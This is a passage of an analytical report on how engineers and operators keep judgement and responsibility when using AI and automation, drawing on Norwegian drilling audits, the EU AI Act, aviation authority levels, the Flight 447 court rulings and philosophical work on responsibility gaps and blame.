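The formulas follow from the assumptions, but the numbers are illustrative, and Siddique acknowledges that nobody has measured them in safety engineering. The comparison also favours the human-first arrangement over serial review, because it assumes that serial review loses 40% of its time and the human-first arrangement loses none, although Siddique writes that time pressure can affect both. With the same 40% cut, the human-first result would fall from 90% to about 67%, slightly below serial review. A company that adopts the human-first arrangement and then shortens the engineer's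 analysis could lose the whole benefit.

Independent analysis has an advantage here because it uses three engineers, while serial review uses one. With one engineer, independent analysis would score 84%. With three engineers and no AI, the same formula still gives almost 88%, so the AI contributes very little in this example. The model also ignores false hazards, so an AI that added 500 imaginary dangers would get the same score, although the engineers would have to read all of them.

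Other evidence makes the effect plausible without confirming its size. Siddique cites a field experiment with 758 consultants, in which AI lowered performance by 19 percentage points on a task beyond the AI's abilities. But the physicians in the sepsis experiment did no worse when they saw a single recommendation than when they had no AI. A direct test would give safety engineers the same system and the same time under each arrangement, then count the real and false hazards they listed. Until someone runs this test, listing hazards before opening the draft is a sensible precaution, but its benefit is uncertain.

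### What professional bodies expect

Professional bodies agree that the engineer remains responsible, but some give more detail than others on how to meet that responsibility. The *Advice Note on AI* (2026) from Engineers Europe, a federation of engineering associations, states that engineers retain responsibility for the final decision and that AI-assisted work should meet the same ethical and safety standards as traditional work. The North Carolina licensing board's *Guidelines on the Use of Artificial Intelligence in Engineering and Surveying Services* (2025) also require engineers to keep detailed records, including calculations, drawings, and data inputs and outputs, to demonstrate responsible charge.

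NSPE's position on competence has been fairly consistent since before modern AI. In 1990 its ethics board accepted that engineers could sign documents prepared with computer-aided design, but wanted them to understand the technology's limits. In a 1998 case, an engineer without relevant experience began offering highway design services after buying a CD-ROM advertised as making the work as easy as clicking a mouse. The board found this unethical. A groundwater specialist likewise isn't qualified to sign a bridge design just because an AI can draft it. Engineers Europe also wants engineers to maintain their competence while using AI.

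NSPE requires engineers to check AI-generated work at least as closely as human work. That is a reasonable minimum, but the same review may catch fewer errors in AI-generated work. A careless junior engineer often leaves signs of carelessness, whereas an AI can write fluently about a system that the reactor doesn't have. Engineer A's client found the AI-written introduction "exceptionally polished", but that polish was no guide to whether the plans were safe. North Carolina's records help by letting a reviewer trace a result to its inputs, although they can't show that the engineer thought about what was missing.

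NSPE is less clear about disclosure. In discussing the case, its board argued that the AI's contribution was large enough to warrant telling the client, under the duty to give credit for engineering work. But it concluded that A had no obligation to do so unless the contract required it, though engineers should consider disclosure when AI plays a significant role. On confidentiality, the board treated uploading the client's information to the open AI tool as equivalent to making it public, so A needed permission before using the tool, whatever A disclosed afterwards.

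Some engineers may keep quiet about AI because they expect more blame if the document is wrong. But disclosure can help the next reviewer decide where to look, especially if it explains how the engineer used the tool. Siddique points out that two hazard tables can look identical even if engineers wrote one and only edited the other. A note that "AI assisted with this analysis" would fit both, so it would be more useful to state which sections the AI drafted, whether the engineer listed the hazards beforehand and who assigned the risk ratings.

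## What procedures and regulators require

Rules about signatures cover the documents engineers issue. Most decisions in a control room or a driller's cabin never become a signed document, so companies and regulators rely on other rules there. These rules may name who decides, require tests before anyone relies on a tool, set operating limits, require a fallback, training and records, or let the person at the controls switch the tool off. Each can support an engineer's judgement, but a company can also comply on paper without changing much. Norway's offshore safety regulator has documented how that happens in a series of audits, most involving a drilling system called Novos.

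### Automated drilling, and how far it is AI

Novos, from the supplier NOV, connects several drilling technologies. Drillers enter settings, and the system carries out parts of the operation. Some rigs also have pipe that sends data up from the well and use a digital twin, a computer model of the well that can help with decisions or control equipment directly.

In its audit reports, the regulator calls this automated drilling control and never describes Novos as AI. The label is not fully settled, because Lootz, Bergh and Heide (2025), who work for the regulator, include automated drilling in their discussion of AI systems that are starting to take direct control of processes under human supervision. Since the audit reports mostly describe conventional automation, they are good evidence about people who supervise automation but weaker evidence about people who judge the output of a learned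 model.

Norway's petroleum safety regulator, Havtil (the Petroleum Safety Authority until 2024), has written to companies that its regulations are technology-neutral and apply to AI as they stand. According to Havtil, users of safety-related AI must be able to monitor and control it safely and effectively at all times, which requires enough trained staff. Fire detection and emergency shutdown systems that have to be independent must stay so even if they contain AI, which gives a control room a fallback that doesn't share the AI's faults.

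### What the drillers did when in doubt

In March 2022 auditors visited Askepott, a rig that the contractor KCA Deutag ran for the oil company Equinor. They interviewed 14 people on board, at the onshore operations centres and in the safety service. Petroleum Safety Authority Norway's *Report after audit of Equinor and KCA Deutag Askepott Oseberg South* (2022) lists seven breaches of the regulations.

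The companies expected drillers to monitor the automation and step in when necessary, but in several situations the system didn't give them the information to do that effectively. Drillers had to enter related settings in both Novos and the older control system, and the two displayed the same quantities, including the weight on the drill bit, differently. Novos sometimes did things the drillers hadn't expected or produced error messages they couldn't interpret. Some said they had lost their "feel" for the well, or found it harder to remember its condition when they were watching instead of drilling.

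When drillers doubted Novos, they switched to manual. The right to disconnect is most useful in this situation, because the driller needs no proof or permission to use it. But drillers also switched when Novos was too slow to meet performance targets, so they changed modes often. Changing modes has its own risks, and people on board knew little about them. The risk assessments did not cover these risks, and KCA Deutag had cancelled a planned measure on the change from automatic to manual. Returning to automatic after a failure could also be difficult.

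The targets may have influenced these choices. Managers tracked some operations to two decimal places, in metres per hour or minutes, and reviewed the figures every morning. A driller who slowed down to check the automation could expect the delay to appear in those figures.

The written procedures gave little help because most were checklists for setting up Novos and did not explain what the driller had to do once it was running. An earlier hazard study had recommended that Equinor, KCA Deutag and NOV clarify who was responsible for operating the combined system. Naming a decision owner prevents arguments about who may act, but the drillers had been named as supervisors without a description of what supervising involved.

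Many alarms in Novos had been active for a long time without anyone acknowledging them. Applications from other suppliers could run inside Novos but had no access to its alarms, so a driller might learn of a dangerous fault only if someone on land telephoned. KCA Deutag analysed the alarm load once a year, using a one-week sample, but its standard did not require the rig to be drilling that week.

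Training had the same weakness. Crews took courses before the software was finished, and the course material didn't match what they later found on the rig. Training on board was mostly help with whatever had just gone wrong, and there was no standard for deciding when someone had learned enough. Staff assessed their own competence on a form that had no specific criteria for these systems. They then forgot some of what they had learned during long gaps between uses. Complete training records would have shown that people attended, but not that they could recover the operation if Novos failed.

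Askepott does not seem to have been an isolated case. Havtil's *Equinor og Transocean well planning and automated drilling control Transocean Enabler* describes an October 2021 audit of another rig that had also found breaches in competence, procedures and alarm management. Lootz and colleagues nevertheless keep meeting managers and developers who argue that AI will be safe because a human will notice and intervene. Few of their projects had assessed whether the human could do so.

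### Qualification before use

Qualifying a technology means showing, before crews depend on it, that it can meet the safety requirements in realistic conditions. The company has to set criteria for developing, testing and using the technology. For drillers, this should mean that someone has already looked for the failures they would otherwise discover during an operation.

Equinor at first treated Novos as an upgrade and began qualifying it two months after signing the purchase contract. Its tests mainly checked whether the hardware and software worked and fitted together. It had no criteria for human factors and could say only that users had taken part. Equinor planned to evaluate Novos after the first three mobile rigs but did not, and the system went into use on at least eight installations. From 2018, Equinor also wrote Novos into its contracts with drilling companies, so the drillers'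 employers had agreed to install it before anyone had shown that it met the requirements.

The regulator ordered Equinor to set proper criteria, qualify the system, and take compensatory measures in the meantime (Petroleum Safety Authority Norway, *Equinor/KCA Deutag*, 2022). After several meetings, Equinor confirmed in September 2025 that it had put Novos on several rigs and planned to add more. It still rated the system at level 4 on its readiness scale, "ready for first use", and the qualification had not advanced since the audit. The regulator called the use of Novos on additional rigs a serious breach and issued a second order (Havtil, 2025).

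| Order | What the company had to do | Deadline | Known result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equinor, 17 June 2022 | Set criteria and qualify Novos | 1 May 2023 | Qualification unchanged in September 2025 |
| | Take compensatory measures until then | 1 October 2022 | Not stated |
| Equinor, 19 December 2025 | Show through qualification that Novos meets the rules before it goes on more rigs | 1 June 2026 | No compliance recorded by August 2026 |
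| Vår Energi, 5 February 2026 | Set criteria and qualify its automated drilling systems | Before use | Not stated |
| | Present a binding plan | Two weeks | Not stated |
| Equinor, 12 May 2026 | Reduce alarms in the Johan Sverdrup control room | 31 August 2027 | Deadline still ahead |
| | Take compensatory measures until then | Eight weeks | Not stated |

More than two years after the deadline, the qualification was no further along, so the main part of the first order had clearly failed. The second order stops Equinor from introducing Novos on more rigs without the required proof, but doesn't require it to remove the system from rigs that already have it. Drillers on those rigs depend on the compensatory measures from 2022, which the regulator's accounts don't describe.

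Auditors interviewed three managers at Vår Energi, another oil company on the Norwegian shelf, in December 2025 and found that the company had no qualification process. According to Havtil, the company considered Novos and a related system, Drilltronics, proven because the industry had used them since 2017. It relied on the suppliers' assessments and on good experience elsewhere. Yet three months before the interviews, Equinor, a major user of Novos, had rated Novos as ready only for first use. If every company treats the others' use as proof, a system can spread through an industry without anyone testing whether a driller can take over from it.

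For some newer systems, Vår Energi used its general change management process, but its acceptance criteria were broad goals that nobody could test against. The order that followed (Havtil, 2026) was more likely to protect drillers than the first Equinor order because it required qualification of the systems before use.

The Troll field is an example of what can happen when technology is not qualified, though nothing suggests that AI was involved. In September 2025, a cutting operation in a well there went ahead without functioning barriers. Investigators found 12 breaches, including the use of technology not qualified for assessing well barriers, according to Offshore's *Equinor ordered to address well control measures following North Sea Troll incident*. The regulator, Havtil, gave Equinor until 17 September 2026 to review its risk analyses, verifications and "signing and escalation matrices",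 the tables that define who must approve a step and who hears about a problem (*Letter to Equinor with order*). Approval and escalation procedures can fail if the people following them have unreliable measurements.

AI makes qualification harder because the model can change after the tests. Lootz and colleagues have seen suppliers change or update digital products without telling the buyer, or fail to document which version of a model was in use. A company might then be running a version that its test report doesn't cover.

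The regulator's letter on AI requires tests that cover failures and accidents as well as normal operation, and recommends criteria for how people and the software perform together. A grid company could apply this to a tool like GridOptions by giving ten operators a plan based on an outdated forecast. It might decide beforehand that at least nine must notice the problem within 15 minutes (these numbers are invented). If only five did, the company would have to improve the display or the training before using the tool, even if every power-flow calculation was correct. Equinor would have learned more about its drillers from a test with this kind of criterion than it did from the acceptance tests.

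### An alarm limit with a standing exemption

An operating limit helps people on shift only if the company keeps to it. Equinor's limit for the central control room of the Johan Sverdrup field was four new alarms every ten minutes. When auditors came in January 2026, the usual rate was about six, and it had been over the limit throughout the previous two years. At that rate, operators get about 430 alarms in a twelve-hour shift, compared with 290 at the limit. In an emergency the number could reach several thousand, and Havtil found that operators could not keep track of them.

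Equinor knew this, and had given itself an internal exemption in 2020 that it kept extending. In the latest application, it acknowledged that people had missed important alarms because there were so many. Operators often suppressed repeating alarms, which reduced the load but could also hide something important. A temporary exemption makes sense while a company repairs a fault, but after five years operators could no longer use the limit as grounds to demand anything.

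Havtil found fault with the alarm systems in 2023 and has since concluded that Equinor did not deal with the problem as promised (Havtil, 2026). Its new order covers the control room's alarms and does not concern Novos or any AI system. However, an AI tool that added its own alerts to such a room would give operators more to monitor when they have no attention to spare.

The control room also had One Button Startup, a function that automated the start-up of the processing plant. It saved time, but operators lost track of what was happening and had to work out which sequences had stopped. They chose not to use central parts of it, and nobody appears to have forced them to.

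But the company learned little from their decision. Users had recorded problems and suggestions in a spreadsheet, but when the project ended, nobody moved these into the system that the responsible staff now used. Equinor was already developing new automated sequences without having evaluated the function. (Swissgrid, by contrast, responded to a neglected tool by letting it act on its own.) The right not to use a tool protects the current shift, but it helps later shifts only if someone is required to find out why operators didn't use the tool.

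In the drillers' cabin, crews described Novos as useful but complex. The first users had taken the supplier's course, but later ones learned on the job, even though several recent arrivals had no experience with the system. Auditors listed this as a possible breach, a less certain finding than the one they made on Askepott. They also found that nobody had analysed how Novos would affect the drillers' work when it was introduced in 2019. A 2025 study of the cabin barely considered it.

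### What the EU AI Act asks of people who oversee AI

The European Union's AI Act puts some of these practices into general law. Annex III of the version adopted in 2024 lists as high-risk AI used as a safety component in road traffic, critical digital infrastructure, or the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. Railways and aviation mostly come under their own sector laws.

Article 14 requires high-risk systems to be designed so that the people overseeing them can understand the system's limits, notice when it malfunctions, interpret its output, remain aware of automation bias, and decide not to use the system, override it or stop it. Article 26 requires the organisation using the system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support, and to keep the logs it controls for at least six months.

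None of this binds a grid company yet. The duties were due to apply to Annex III systems from 2 August 2026, but an amending law postponed them to 2 December 2027, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). The amendment took effect on 27 July 2026 (Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today*, 2026). The delay covers all the rules for high-risk systems in sections 1 to 3 of the Act's third chapter (Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*), including both oversight articles.

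Under the amendment, most of the high-risk rules no longer apply directly to AI built into machinery, and manufacturers follow the EU's Machinery Regulation instead, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*. An engineer may therefore work alongside two AI systems under different laws.

Whether a tool counts as high-risk will not always be obvious. Lootz and colleagues expect AI in the energy sector to qualify because energy supply is critical infrastructure. But under the Act's wording, the classification depends on whether the AI is a safety component. Software that trips a gas valve seems to qualify. A company might argue that GridOptions doesn't, because it only proposes plans and an operator checks them. If that argument succeeded, operators who rely on such a tool would not be entitled to these protections, even though a bad plan could still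 cause an outage.

"Authority" is probably the most valuable word in the two articles for engineers, because it means that a company that makes someone responsible for oversight must also let that person reject the output. The duty on automation bias is much easier to reduce to a formality, since a supplier could try to meet it with a warning in the manual. A warning did little for the pilots who diverted to Hanover. A stop button can also become a formality if nobody has practised running the plant without the AI.

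### Levels of authority in aviation

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) classifies AI by how much authority the user keeps. Its 2024 concept paper on machine learning defines three levels, each divided in two.

| Level | What the AI does | User's authority |
|---|---|---|
| 1A | Gathers or analyses information | Full |
| 1B | Supports a decision, for example by proposing options | Full |
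| 2A | Carries out actions under the user's direction | Full |
| 2B | Decides and acts while the user supervises | Partial |
| 3A | Decides and acts, and the user steps in when alerted | Limited |
| 3B | Decides and acts without supervision | None |

Assistance mode corresponds to level 1. An aid that suggests a heading to an air traffic controller would be at 1B. If the aid sent the heading to the aircraft itself while the controller watched, it would be at 2B, and the controller would need a way to notice and reverse a bad instruction. The concept paper is non-binding guidance, but it gives developers and regulators a common way to agree, before anyone builds the display, on what they expect of the user.

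On Askepott, Novos acted while drillers supervised, which is roughly level 2 of the scheme, but the procedures dealt mainly with setup. Stating the level could have made it easier to see that instructions for supervising were missing.

However, a level describes only how a system is meant to work. The controllers at Shannon had the same formal authority in heavy and light traffic, but they accepted more advice when busy. To find out how much authority controllers have in practice, an airspace manager would need to measure how often they have time to consider an alternative.

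### American rules about who decides

American rules for power grids and nuclear plants mostly specify who may act, as they did long before AI. The North American Electric Reliability Corporation, which sets mandatory standards for the bulk power grid, requires certified operators in real-time control positions. When a transmission operator issues an operating instruction, power plants and distribution companies must comply unless doing so is physically impossible or would breach safety, equipment or legal requirements. An AI tool has no such authority, so its plan binds others only when the operator's organisation issues it as an instruction.

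As of 2025, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's regulations reserved a reactor's controls for licensed operators. In an emergency, a plant could depart from its licence conditions if this was immediately necessary to protect the public, no permitted action was adequate, and at least one licensed senior operator approved. This is unusually strong support for judgement, because it specifies who may set the rules aside when following them would be dangerous.

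Neither set of rules can ensure that the named person thinks independently. A certified operator who reads out whatever plan the software ranks first still satisfies the staffing requirement. The rules also don't give operators more time or information for checking the plan.

In December 2025, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency and partner agencies in several countries published principles for AI in operational technology, the hardware and software that control physical equipment. The agencies advise owners of critical infrastructure to keep humans involved in oversight and to build in failsafes so that an AI failure doesn't disable the plant. The principles are voluntary, so an engineer can cite them when asking for a manual fallback but can't use them to compel an employer to provide one.

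### Whom a record protects

A record of each recommendation would make many of these duties easier to check. *A Generative AI-Driven Reliability Layer for Action-Oriented Disaster Resilience* (Lim, 2026) describes a municipal pilot of Climate RADAR, a system that turns information about floods and heatwaves into recommended actions for residents, volunteers and city staff. In interviews, staff asked who would be responsible if a recommendation was wrong. In response, the pilot logged every recommendation with the time, model version and data sources.

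Lim reports that the logging increased trust among staff to an average of 4.4 out of 5. But the paper's results table gives almost the same figure, 4.41, for the 52 participants in a user study, so the rating may not have come from the city's staff. The study's comparison with the older way of working, which scored 3.38, covers the entire system, including its clearer advice, so it can't show what the logging contributed. The trust score also doesn't answer the staff's question, since a log can establish what the software recommended without settling who is responsible for it.

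The three logged details are still valuable because, with the right model version and data, an investigator could find out whether a bad recommendation came from a stale forecast or a faulty update. But they describe only the software. To judge the person's decision, an investigator would also need to know what was on the screen, what else was happening and how long the person had to decide. Climate RADAR's design requires an operator to confirm drastic steps such as citywide sirens, and the system also logs the reasons and evidence.

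Whom a log helps depends on what it leaves out. Suppose that in the overload case, the senior operator accepted a plan at 11:52 that was based on a four-hour-old forecast. A log containing only the plan and the click helps the employer show that a human made the final decision. If the log also records that the screen hid the forecast's age and that 60 alarms arrived in the previous half hour, the operator can use it to explain why the plan looked sound. Those details would also help the public, because the company or its regulator could fix the display before another operator made the same mistake.

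If engineers have to give a reason only when they override an AI's plan, the extra work can discourage them from rejecting it. When the stakes are high, a company could also ask for a short reason for accepting a plan. In other cases, it could automatically save a record of what was on the screen.

The AI Act requires logs to be kept for at least six months. That is long enough for a switching plan, whose effects appear the same day. But if a maintenance model predicts that a transformer will last another two years, the log could be deleted before anyone learns that the prediction was wrong. Members of the public may not see the records either. The Act gives people a right to an explanation of some decisions based on high-risk AI, but it exempts critical infrastructure, so they depend on a regulator to check the records for them.

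A regulator can investigate an incident only if it knows about it. As of 2025, according to Lootz and colleagues, the Norwegian offshore industry had no criteria for reporting incidents involving AI, and companies had reported none. The absence of reports is weak evidence of safety, because an investigator might record a bad AI forecast as an operator's mistake or an equipment fault without asking where the forecast came from.

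Employees can also benefit from a regulator's records if they get to see them. In its letter about the second Novos order, Havtil told Equinor to inform the workers' elected representatives, including the safety delegates, of the decision. A driller who wanted to question the use of Novos on another rig could then cite a published finding instead of relying on personal doubts.

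## Who is blamed, and how the prospect of blame changes decisions

After an accident, people usually start assigning blame long before an investigator has read the logs, and they tend to start with whoever was at the controls. Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, argues that automation makes this worse because it takes over much of the control while the operator keeps nearly all of the responsibility. The operator then absorbs the blame and protects the technology's reputation, much as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. Engineers who expect to be blamed in this way may treat an AI recommendation differently.

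### What the pilots of Flight 447 could control

One of Elish's main cases is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic on 1 June 2009 while flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris, killing all 228 people on board. The Airbus A330 had conventional automation, not AI. Ice crystals blocked the sensors that measure airspeed. Without reliable airspeed readings, the autopilot disconnected and the flight computer turned off the protection that normally keeps a pilot from stalling the aircraft. In a stall, the wings meet the air at too steep an angle and lose lift.

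Two co-pilots were flying while the captain rested. To recover from a stall, a pilot has to point the nose down, but one of the co-pilots kept pulling it up. The wings' angle to the air, which should have been about 3 degrees, reached 41. The aircraft hit the sea four minutes and twenty seconds after the sensors froze.

| What went wrong | What the pilots controlled | What others controlled |
|---|---|---|
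| Ice blocked the speed sensors | Nothing | Airbus knew of the problem and had begun replacing the sensors, but not yet on this aircraft |
| The autopilot disconnected and alarms sounded | How they responded | How much the display explained |
| The nose went up and stayed up | The stick | Their training for a stall at high altitude |
| One pilot pushed the stick while the other pulled | Whether they told each other | The design of the sticks, which gave neither pilot any feel of what the other was doing |
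| The stall warning stopped at extreme angles and came back when the nose dropped | Nothing | The logic of the warning, which seemed to punish the right response |

The pilot may also have been following bad advice from the flight director, a display that shows a pilot how to steer. The French investigators' report suggested that the pilot had obeyed its commands to pitch up, according to AIN's *Final AF447 Report Suggests Pilot Slavishly Followed Flight Director Pitch-Up Commands* (2012).

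Elish argues that pilots are blamed partly because of how regulators certify autopilots. An autopilot passes if it works as specified and gives the pilot a set amount of time to take over, but certification doesn't cover whether a pilot can understand the situation in that time. The software on Flight 447 met its certification requirements, so the pilots were the only part of the system that could officially have failed. American aviation rules also make the pilot in command "directly responsible" for the aircraft, and courts have consistently upheld this.

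The investigators listed several causes, including training and the feedback the crew got from the aircraft. American news coverage focused on the pilots. Elish cites a CNN story that didn't mention until its second half that Airbus already knew about the sensors.

### Do trained professionals keep their duties?

Pilots have real duties, and passengers depend on them most when the automation fails. Elish concedes that the crew should have had enough knowledge and time to fix a fairly simple problem. If every mistake counted as a fault of the system, professional duty would mean little.

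Elish argues that the crew had a duty but little chance of performing it. The two co-pilots had spent most of their flying hours in highly automated Airbuses, where pilots mainly monitor the automation. Decades of research had already shown that people lose skills this way and cope badly when they suddenly have to take over from a machine.

The investigators' remarks support both sides. Their director, Jean-Paul Troadec, said the same situation could have occurred with a different crew, according to Skift. The chief investigator, Alain Bouillard, said that only a well-experienced crew that clearly understood the situation would have stabilised the aircraft, the German broadcaster DW reported. If most crews would have failed, blaming these pilots does little to prevent the next accident and better training might do a lot, but what these pilots did still mattered if some crews would have succeeded.

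Elish's answer is a good reason not to put all the blame on the operator, but a much weaker reason not to blame the operator at all. It is also a stronger defence for some engineers than for others. An engineer who signs a calculation without opening it had the time and information to check it, whereas the operator in the overload case had little chance of noticing that the forecast was stale, because the screen hid its age.

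The operators at Three Mile Island, an American nuclear plant, were closer to the second position. In 1979 a relief valve jammed open and cooling water drained away. The control room had no direct reading of the water level in the reactor, so operators used the level in an auxiliary tank as a guide, and that tank stayed full. They believed there was too much water and shut off the emergency pumps, and over a third of the core melted. The presidential commission found systemic problems at the plant, but wrote that "except for human failures" the accident would have been a minor incident.

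Operators are not always blamed. In the 1980s a radiation therapy machine, the Therac-25, gave patients massive overdoses while its screen showed that it had delivered no dose. The New York Times blamed a computer mistake. Elish points out that the technicians had almost no way of knowing about the fault, and that the accidents became public nearly two years after the first overdose, when inquiries had already traced the fault to the manufacturer. This suggests that operators are most likely to be blamed in the first days after a well-publicised accident. But Elish studied only a handful of famous cases and mostly American coverage, which is not enough to establish how often moral crumple zones form.

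### Seventeen years in the French courts

The courts took much longer than the newspapers to judge Flight 447, and for now their conclusion is different. Investigating judges dropped the case against Airbus and Air France in 2019, an appeal court revived it in 2021, and a criminal court acquitted both companies in 2023. It found some "imprudence" but "no indisputable link of causality" with the crash, according to Claims Journal's *Airbus, Air France Found Guilty in 2009 Rio-Paris Crash* (2026). On 21 May 2026 the Cour d'appel de Paris (2026) convicted both of involuntary manslaughter and fined each €225,000, the maximum.

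The court's summary, *Les fautes retenues* (2026), lists four faults by Airbus. The company underrated the seriousness of the sensor failure, and a higher rating would have made it possible to ground the aircraft. It was slow to inform airlines and did not introduce a new procedure for recovering from a stall. It also did not design the display to explain the failure in its first seconds, although the court thought even a generic message about the cause would have let the crew respond correctly. Air France did not train its crews properly for this failure, or turn their reports of similar incidents in 2008 and 2009 into useful guidance.

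The court counted a missing explanation as negligence by the manufacturer, so the finding about the display could matter to anyone who builds a decision tool. The finding about the reports resembles what happened on Johan Sverdrup, where operators' complaints about an automated start-up stayed in a spreadsheet.

The court rejected Airbus's argument that the pilots' mistakes alone caused the crash. It held the companies "solely and entirely responsible", according to Arab News' *French court finds Air France, Airbus guilty of involuntary manslaughter*. The summary more cautiously describes each fault as an indirect but certain contribution, so the verdict doesn't rule out mistakes by the pilots. Their union, SNPL (2026), welcomed the verdict and called it unacceptable to make pilots bear the responsibility alone.

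Airbus and Air France are both appealing the ruling. In *AF447 Flight* (2026), Airbus announced an appeal to France's highest court and noted that the conviction contradicts the 2019 dismissal and the 2023 acquittal. Analysts quoted in Insurance Journal's *Airbus, Air France Found Guilty of Manslaughter Over 2009 Atlantic Crash* (2026) doubted that the ruling would change regulators' views of the accident, and the fine equals a few minutes of either company's revenue.

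Another Paris court fined the airline Swiftair the same sum in September 2026 over a 2014 crash that killed 116 people, according to France-Guyane's *Ouagadougou-Alger* (2026). French courts are willing to hold companies responsible, not only pilots, but a human operator may wait more than a decade for such a ruling.

### Nobody, or the organisation?

Elish assumes that someone other than the operator deserves a larger share of the blame. In 2004, the philosopher Andreas Matthias raised the possibility that no one can fairly be blamed, which philosophers call the responsibility gap. As *Do GenAI avatars open new responsibility gaps?* summarizes the argument, a machine that humans programmed can't bear blame because it isn't a moral agent. If it learns so well that its programmers can't foresee everything it will do, they can't fairly be blamed either.

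Suppose a maintenance model rates a transformer as healthy because of a pattern in its training data that nobody knew about, and the transformer explodes. The engineer had no reason to doubt the rating, and the developers had tested the model properly. On Matthias's account, nobody may meet the conditions for blame. Somebody could still owe an explanation. *Responsibility Gaps and Retributive Dispositions*, a 2024 paper, distinguishes a gap in culpability, meaning justified blame and legal liability, from gaps in accountability, where people can't trace or explain what happened. Good records of the model's training and tests might close the accountability gap but leave the culpability gap open.

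Several philosophers deny that the gap exists. One of them, Christian List, suggests that AI systems might themselves be responsible, as organisations can be. *Delegated agency and moral responsibility in artificial intelligence*, from April 2026, keeps responsibility with humans and spreads it over several layers of people. On this view, gaps come from the way people delegate work to machines, not from the machine's complexity. A company would create a gap, for example, by having a model rate transformers without assigning anyone to question the ratings.

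In *Unsafe at any AUC*, Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026) go furthest towards blaming the organisation. They argue that disasters that look like freak accidents usually involved known hazards, and that incentives, culture and company structure kept anyone from acting on them. They also reject the idea that AI is too new for this history to apply. In one of their examples, Boeing argued to regulators that a new subsystem on the 737 MAX was safe because it had worked in a military tanker. But it differed in important ways on the airliner, nobody told the pilots, and fatal accidents followed. Vår Energi made the same kind of case for its drilling systems, arguing that they had worked well elsewhere.

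The main disagreement is therefore about what people could have known. Matthias's argument applies only to failures that nobody could have foreseen, whereas Kroll and colleagues expect to find a warning that somebody ignored. Flight 447 fits their account well, because crews had reported the sensor problem. The transformer with the hidden pattern fits Matthias's if the tests were adequate. An investigator has to look for an ignored warning before concluding that there was none, so it makes sense to start with the organisation.

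Blaming the organisation doesn't guarantee that anyone answers for the harm. *From liability gaps to liability overlaps*, a 2025 paper on liability law, describes four ways in which legal liability can fail to match responsibility. No actor may be liable, the wrong actor may be liable (such as the nearest human operator), or each actor may escape liability, either because several actors are involved or because several legal regimes apply. For example, if a grid company, a weather service and a software supplier all contributed to a blackout, each could blame the other two. *Find the Gap*, from 2024, argues that members of large organisations rarely hold roles in which they have to answer to the people they might harm.

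### How expected blame moves the threshold

Suppose that following wrong advice and overriding right advice each do 10 units of harm. An engineer who cares only about harm should override when the advice is more than 50% likely to be wrong. If overriding right advice also brings the engineer 20 units of personal blame, the total for that mistake rises to 30 units, three times the total for following wrong advice. An engineer who counts both harm and blame should then override only when the advice is at least three times as likely to be wrong as right, which raises the threshold to 75%. If the blame falls on following wrong advice instead, the threshold drops to 25%.

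In general, let *H*ₒ be the harm from overriding right advice and *B*ₒ the blame for it, and let *H*𝒻 and *B*𝒻 be the harm and blame for following wrong advice. If the chance that the advice is wrong is *p*, following it costs the engineer *p*(*H*𝒻 + *B*𝒻) on average, and overriding it costs (1 − *p*)(*H*ₒ + *B*ₒ). Overriding is cheaper when

*p* > (*H*ₒ + *B*ₒ) ÷ (*H*ₒ + *B*ₒ + *H*𝒻 + *B*𝒻).

| Situation | Harm if right advice is overridden | Harm if wrong advice is followed | Blame | Override when the chance of error exceeds |
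|---|---|---|---|---|
| No blame | 10 | 10 | None | 50% |
| Blame for overriding | 10 | 10 | 20 for overriding right advice | 75% |
| Blame for following | 10 | 10 | 20 for following wrong advice | 25% |
| Blame for both | 10 | 10 | 20 for either mistake | 50% |
| Dangerous plan, no blame | 10 | 90 | None | 10% |
| Dangerous plan, blame for overriding | 10 | 90 | 20 for overriding right advice | 25% |

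The last two rows show how blame could endanger the public. If a dangerous plan has a 20% chance of being wrong, following it does 18 units of harm on average and overriding it does 8. The engineer in the last row would still follow it, because for that engineer an override totals 24 units once blame is included.

Equal blame for both mistakes leaves the threshold at 50%, but it makes both accepting and overriding the advice unpleasant. If the advice has a 60% chance of being wrong, overriding it does 4 units of harm on average but leaves the engineer 12 units worse off on average. An engineer who can avoid blame by escalating might do so even if the delay does 8 units of harm, twice as much as a prompt override would do on average.

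Blame also has less effect when it is unlikely. A manager with a usage target may notice every override, while a lawsuit over bad advice may never come. With the original harms of 10, suppose a reprimand for overriding right advice is certain and adds 5 units of harm, while a lawsuit for following wrong advice would add 200 but has a 1% chance. The lawsuit then counts for only 2 units, less than the reprimand, and the threshold is 15 ÷ 27, or about 56%.

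Lawyers are already warning companies about lawsuits over AI risk scores that nobody overrode. Morgan Lewis' *Using AI to Improve Safety* (2026) describes a model that gives a risky task a lower score because it has gone well before, even though the weather or the crew has changed. If someone is hurt, the law firm expects difficult questions about why nobody overrode the score. It advises companies to let supervisors stop work whatever the AI indicates. Supervisors are less likely to use that authority if they are criticised each time they stop work and nothing turns out to be wrong.

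The formula leaves a lot out. Engineers rarely know the chance that advice is wrong, and automation bias can make them underestimate it. Few people could measure their reputation and a stranger's injury on the same scale, and many engineers would accept blame to protect the public. The prospect of blame may also make people check decisions more carefully, but the formula misses this benefit because it treats the chance that advice is wrong as fixed. It is most useful for working out which way a company's rules push people. For example, the site manager who congratulated a shift manager on an unnecessary reactor shutdown was reducing the blame for caution.

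### Whom people blame when AI is involved

To use the formula for real engineers, a company would need to know how much blame follows each kind of mistake. The closest experiments are about bank loans and selfish behaviour, and their participants weren't judging engineers.

*AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-human teams* (Nyilasy, Bastian and colleagues, 2026) reports four studies with about 1,800 participants in total. Participants read about a two-member bank team whose loan decisions had gone wrong, for instance by discriminating against applicants. The description didn't make clear which member had caused the mistake. Some participants read that a person had worked with an AI system, and others that the person had worked with another human. They then rated that person's responsibility out of 100.

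The person received 7 to 14 points more blame when the partner was an AI. This happened even when participants imagined themselves as the person, although people usually try to shift blame away from themselves. Nyilasy and colleagues found that participants saw the AI as less autonomous, and think this led participants to treat the human as the one with a real choice. The researchers did not preregister the studies by publicly fixing their analysis in advance, but the effect appeared in all four.

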